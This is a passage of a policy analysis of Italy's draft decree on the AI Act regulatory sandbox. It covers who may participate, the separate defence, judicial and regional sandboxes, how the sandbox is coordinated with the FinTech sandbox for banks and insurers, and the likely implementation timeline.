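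The municipality has its own duties, including human oversight and an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights. Under the June draft, the maximum fine for breaching deployers' duties is €1 million or 0.5% of turnover, whichever is higher, and the article on fines does not exempt public bodies. The municipality's maximum fine would be more than eight times the firm's. Article 57(12), which sets out the protection from fines, does not mention deployers, so the municipality would be wise to settle with the authorities whether it is covered before the tests begin.

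## Which businesses and public bodies take part, and through which sandbox

Only providers and prospective providers can apply to the Italian AI sandbox, but other organisations can join them as partners, give technical help or be consulted on the sandbox's priorities. The decree allows separate sandboxes for defence-related, judicial and local projects, and banks and insurers can also use the FinTech sandbox.

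The details come from the June draft. Judging by the articles Studio Cataldi cites, the final decree keeps the draft's numbering at least up to Article 17, but the sandbox provisions come later and may have been renumbered.

| Role | Who can take it | Open to public administrations? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider or prospective provider | Whoever develops a system, or has one developed, to sell it or use it under their own name | Yes |
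| Partner of a provider | Deployers, such as hospitals, municipalities and banks | Yes |
| Technical support | Universities, research bodies, certifiers, testing facilities, innovation hubs, companies and individual researchers | Yes, mainly public universities and research bodies |
| Guest at Operating Group meetings | Administrations responsible for the subject of an admitted project | Yes, and only to them |
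| Consulted party | Anyone with an interest in the sandbox | The draft does not exclude them |

### Public bodies as providers and partners

Under the AI Act, a public body that commissions an AI system and runs it under its own name is the provider, even if a contractor wrote the code. A region that does this with software to manage hospital waiting lists, for example, can apply to the sandbox itself. If it instead buys a finished product, it is a deployer and has to persuade the seller to apply.

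Deployers can offer developers real cases to test on, and they can see how a system performs before they buy it. But the Italian draft gives them no status of their own. Its Article 26 mentions only providers and prospective providers, and the possibility of a partnership comes from the AI Act. The joint decree on access would have to specify whether a deployer that joins as a partner signs the sandbox plan and receives the exit report.

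If a public partner such as a municipality spends a year helping a company improve its software and then puts out a tender for the same kind of software, that company starts with an advantage. Procurement law requires the public partner to prevent that advantage from distorting competition, for example by giving the other bidders the information the company gained from the project.

Article 27 of the Italian government's draft makes "broad and equal" access a general objective that the Coordination Committee must respect when setting the order of selection. A private applicant could cite this objective if the Committee's priorities left little room for anything except ministries' own projects.

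### Technical support

The Operating Group can bring a university or research centre into a single project to assess a technical question or a particular area of risk. Universities can also put themselves forward. For instance, a speech recognition laboratory might offer to check whether a medical dictation system understands patients with strong regional accents.

The Ministry of University and Research helps set requirements and so influences what a project in its field has to demonstrate, but the Operating Group selects the participants.

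The National Research Council (CNR), Italy's largest public research body, can provide scientific support, validate a project's methods, analyse its risks and carry out independent technical checks. Some of these tasks can conflict. For example, if CNR researchers help a developer design a test for bias and then verify the result, they are partly checking their own work. The protocols that govern CNR's involvement could prevent this by giving the two jobs to different teams.

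Article 29 lets AgID and ACN involve other organisations, either through joint agreements or separately within each agency's remit. These include certifiers, standards bodies, companies, research laboratories, centres of excellence, testing and experimentation facilities, and European digital innovation hubs, which help small firms and public bodies adopt new technology. The EU co-finances the testing and experimentation facilities so that developers can try AI in realistic surroundings. One of them, AgrifoodTEF, tests AI and robots for farming and is coordinated by the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Trento.

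For a small firm, a hub may be the most useful of these, because it can help with the application and the technical documents before the Operating Group sees them. Article 58(3) of the AI Act requires sandboxes to direct participants to such services where relevant. Under Article 29 of the Italian draft, the agencies "may" involve these organisations but do not have to, so that article alone does not show what help a firm can expect.

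One stated purpose of Article 29 is to make the best use of resources, which is understandable given AgID's staff shortage, but neither Article 28 nor Article 29 provides money for the helpers. A university might accept a project for its research value, but a commercial laboratory would probably want a fee.

A certifier knows what evidence it expects, so its advice could save a developer months of work. But the AI Act bars certifiers from activities, particularly consultancy, that conflict with their independence. A certifier that had advised a participant might then be unable to certify the product. The draft puts AgID in charge of supervising certifiers' cooperation, and AgID could limit them to explaining the procedure in general terms.

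Companies may also hesitate to show their work to outside helpers who could be competitors. The draft binds only AgID and ACN to confidentiality, although the AI Act binds everyone involved in applying the Act. The cooperation agreements should bind the helpers too and let a participant object to a particular helper.

According to the Senato della Repubblica file, Article 7(3) lets AgID and the market surveillance authorities make agreements with universities, public research bodies, arts academies and higher technical institutes for research, testing and training projects. A company that joins one of these projects is not in the sandbox, so it does not get an exit report or the protection from fines.

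### Consultation

Business associations have no seat on the Coordination Committee or in the Operating Group. Their formal way to contribute is the consultation on the sandbox's strategy under Article 27(1). This consultation is optional, and the draft does not define "interested party" or specify whether the agencies must publish the replies.

An early consultation would be worthwhile because ACN and AgID have to decide how small firms' priority will work and have little evidence of which companies would apply. Patient groups, trade unions and consumer associations could also point out risks that developers have less reason to mention.

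### Separate sandboxes and the decrees they need

Joint decrees are enough to complete the rules of the main sandbox. Under Article 30, every other sandbox needs a regulation, which the two agencies propose and the Prime Minister adopts by decree.

| Subject | Further act | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Italian AI sandbox | Joint decrees of AgID and ACN | The Coordination Committee coordinates |
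| AI with civilian and military uses | Regulation by decree of the Prime Minister | Ministry of Defence gives its views |
| AI for judicial work | Regulation by decree of the Prime Minister | Ministry of Justice gives its views |
| Regional, local and cross-border sandboxes | Regulation by decree of the Prime Minister | Conferenza Unificata gives its views |
| Coordination with the FinTech sandbox | Decree of the Prime Minister | Bank of Italy, CONSOB and IVASS must agree; the Economy Ministry gives its views |

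Regulations take longer than joint decrees because they normally go to the Council of State for an opinion and to the Court of Auditors for registration. Article 30 sets no deadline for any of them. One regulation could cover several sandboxes, which would save time if the ministries were ready at the same time.

#### Civilian and military uses

A drone that uses heat sensors to find earthquake survivors could also find soldiers, which makes it a "dual-use" system. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but it does apply to this drone when a company sells it to a fire brigade.

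The draft does not specify how much military potential a system must have to belong in the separate sandbox. Translation software, image recognition and many delivery-planning programs have obvious military uses. If AgID and ACN interpret military potential broadly, they would send a large share of ordinary applicants to a sandbox that will not exist until the Prime Minister adopts its regulation. It would make more sense to reserve the separate sandbox for systems that a company is developing for both civilian and military markets, and to admit the rest to the main one.

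#### Judicial work

Software that helps a judge research the law or interpret the facts is high-risk under the AI Act. Article 15 of Law 132/2025 leaves decisions on the law, the facts and the evidence to the judge. Under the same article, until the AI Act is fully in effect, AI trials in the ordinary courts need authorisation from the Ministry of Justice, which must first consult AgID and ACN.

The judicial sandbox would cover AI models as well as complete systems. A developer could therefore bring in a language model trained on court judgments before building a product around it. Article 30 does not specify whether a developer admitted to the sandbox would still need the ministry's authorisation.

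The more serious gap is that Article 30 requires the agencies to consult only the Ministry of Justice, and not the Garante, when they design the sandbox. The Garante supervises high-risk AI in the justice system, so it would inspect a judge's research tool once the developer released it. A developer could spend months following advice from AgID and ACN and then be inspected by an authority that had no part in that advice. Court files contain so much personal data that the AI Act would bring the Garante into most of these projects anyway, so it would be simpler for the agencies to involve the Garante when they write the regulation.

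#### Regional, local and cross-border sandboxes

The AI Act permits additional sandboxes at regional or local level, and joint ones with other member states. A regional sandbox would make sense in Italy because the regions run the health service and own much of the data that a medical AI project needs. Regional authorities also know which of their hospitals could host a test.

Under Article 30, a region cannot open an AI Act sandbox alone. AgID and ACN must propose the regulation, the Conferenza Unificata must give its views, and the Prime Minister must adopt it. Tuscany's initiative for a sandbox on AI and cybersecurity would have to follow this procedure to qualify as an AI Act sandbox.

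A regional programme can offer laboratories, grants and legal advice without being a sandbox set up by a competent authority. However, the AI Act allows only sandboxes with that status to issue official exit reports and protect participants from fines. Many kinds of innovation scheme are called "sandboxes", so a company considering a regional programme should first check whether it has this status.

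Cross-border sandboxes would suit a product meant for several countries, such as software for trains between Italy and Austria. Each country's authorities would see the same tests, so the developer would have less to repeat. Article 29(3) of the draft also allows a modest form of cooperation that does not need a new sandbox: the main Italian sandbox can join cross-border pilot projects and promote mutual recognition of results.

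### The choice for banks and insurers

The FinTech sandbox lets companies test new financial services under the supervision of the Bank of Italy, CONSOB or IVASS. Tests can last up to 18 months, with lighter capital requirements and simpler procedures. The law that created the FinTech sandbox lists AI among the technologies it is meant to encourage, so some projects could fit either this sandbox or the AI one.

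The Ministry of Economy and Finance's 2025 draft regulation for the FinTech sandbox distinguishes tests by where they take place (MEF, 2025). A company can test in the live market with real customers, within limits agreed with the authorities, or outside the market with only parties that share an interest in the project. Some live tests include derogations, where the authorities set aside certain rules for the duration of the test.

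Articles 26 to 31 of the June draft contain no general power to allow tests in the AI sandbox by derogation from regulations and authorisation schemes, although Il Sole 24 Ore's *Hi-tech rules* reported that the sandbox would allow them. A derogation in the FinTech sandbox could not release a bank from the AI Act either, because Italian authorities cannot waive an EU regulation.

Article 30(4) leaves the FinTech sandbox's powers intact and allows financial institutions' AI systems to be tested against the AI Act in the Italian AI sandbox as well. The draft's definition of financial institutions covers banks, insurers, fund managers, crowdfunding platforms, crypto-asset firms, insurance intermediaries and the banking arm of the post office. A software company that sells to them can also use this route, since the article includes systems that financial institutions only use.

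The choice depends on what the company needs to find out:

- A bank has built a model that scores loan applicants and wants to know whether its checks for bias are good enough. This is a question about the AI Act, so the bank should choose the AI sandbox.
- A start-up wants to try a new payment service on a few hundred customers before it meets every licensing requirement. It needs the FinTech sandbox, even if the service includes a chatbot.
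- An insurer plans a new kind of health policy and an AI system to set the price. It may need the FinTech sandbox for the policy and the AI sandbox for the pricing system.

The insurer's case is the difficult one, because the draft does not specify whether an insurer could apply once for both sandboxes or use the same test results in both. The Prime Minister's decree on coordination is supposed to deal with this. The Bank of Italy, CONSOB and IVASS must all agree to the decree, so any of them could hold it up, but the Economy Ministry need only be consulted. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the government adjusted the measure until the last minute to coordinate it with the ministry's FinTech scheme, and described this as a sign of tension between departments.

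Under the draft, the financial authorities attend the Operating Group's meetings on these projects but have no vote. This is a little odd for the loan-scoring model, since the Bank of Italy will enforce the AI Act on that system once it is released. IVASS is in the same position for AI that prices life and health insurance. According to the government's explanation, the Act's current list of high-risk uses has no equivalent category for CONSOB, although the draft leaves room for one.

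Banks should ask for the Bank of Italy's guidance in writing, because having the regulator at a meeting may not be enough to extend the sandbox's protection from fines to breaches of banking law. A bank would seek guidance on recruitment software mainly from ACN.

Article 33 of the draft adds ACN to the FinTech Committee, the Economy Ministry body that promotes financial technology and brings the relevant authorities together. AgID and the Garante are already members. The likely reason for adding ACN is that, with both AI agencies as members, the Committee can spot projects that raise questions under the AI Act and send them to the right place. ACN also has cybersecurity expertise, which matters to any company handling payments.

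### How long the FinTech sandbox took

The FinTech sandbox is the nearest Italian precedent, and it started slowly. The law behind it dates from 28 June 2019, and the Economy Ministry issued the implementing rules 22 months later, on 30 April 2021. Companies could first apply between November 2021 and January 2022. Applications did not reopen until November 2023, and then for only about a month.

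A company that missed the first window waited almost two years for another chance, a long time for a start-up with a product to sell. AgID and ACN could avoid this by accepting applications all year, or at least by announcing the dates well in advance. By 2025 the ministry was consulting on a replacement for the 2021 rules (MEF, *Documento per la consultazione pubblica*, 2025).

AgID and ACN have a little over nine months from the day the decree took effect to the EU's new deadline of 2 August 2027. If they took 22 months, as the FinTech rules did, they would finish in August 2028, a year late. They should be faster, because the main AI sandbox needs only joint decrees, while the FinTech rules needed a ministerial regulation. The defence, judicial and regional sandboxes do need regulations, so companies may wait longer for those.
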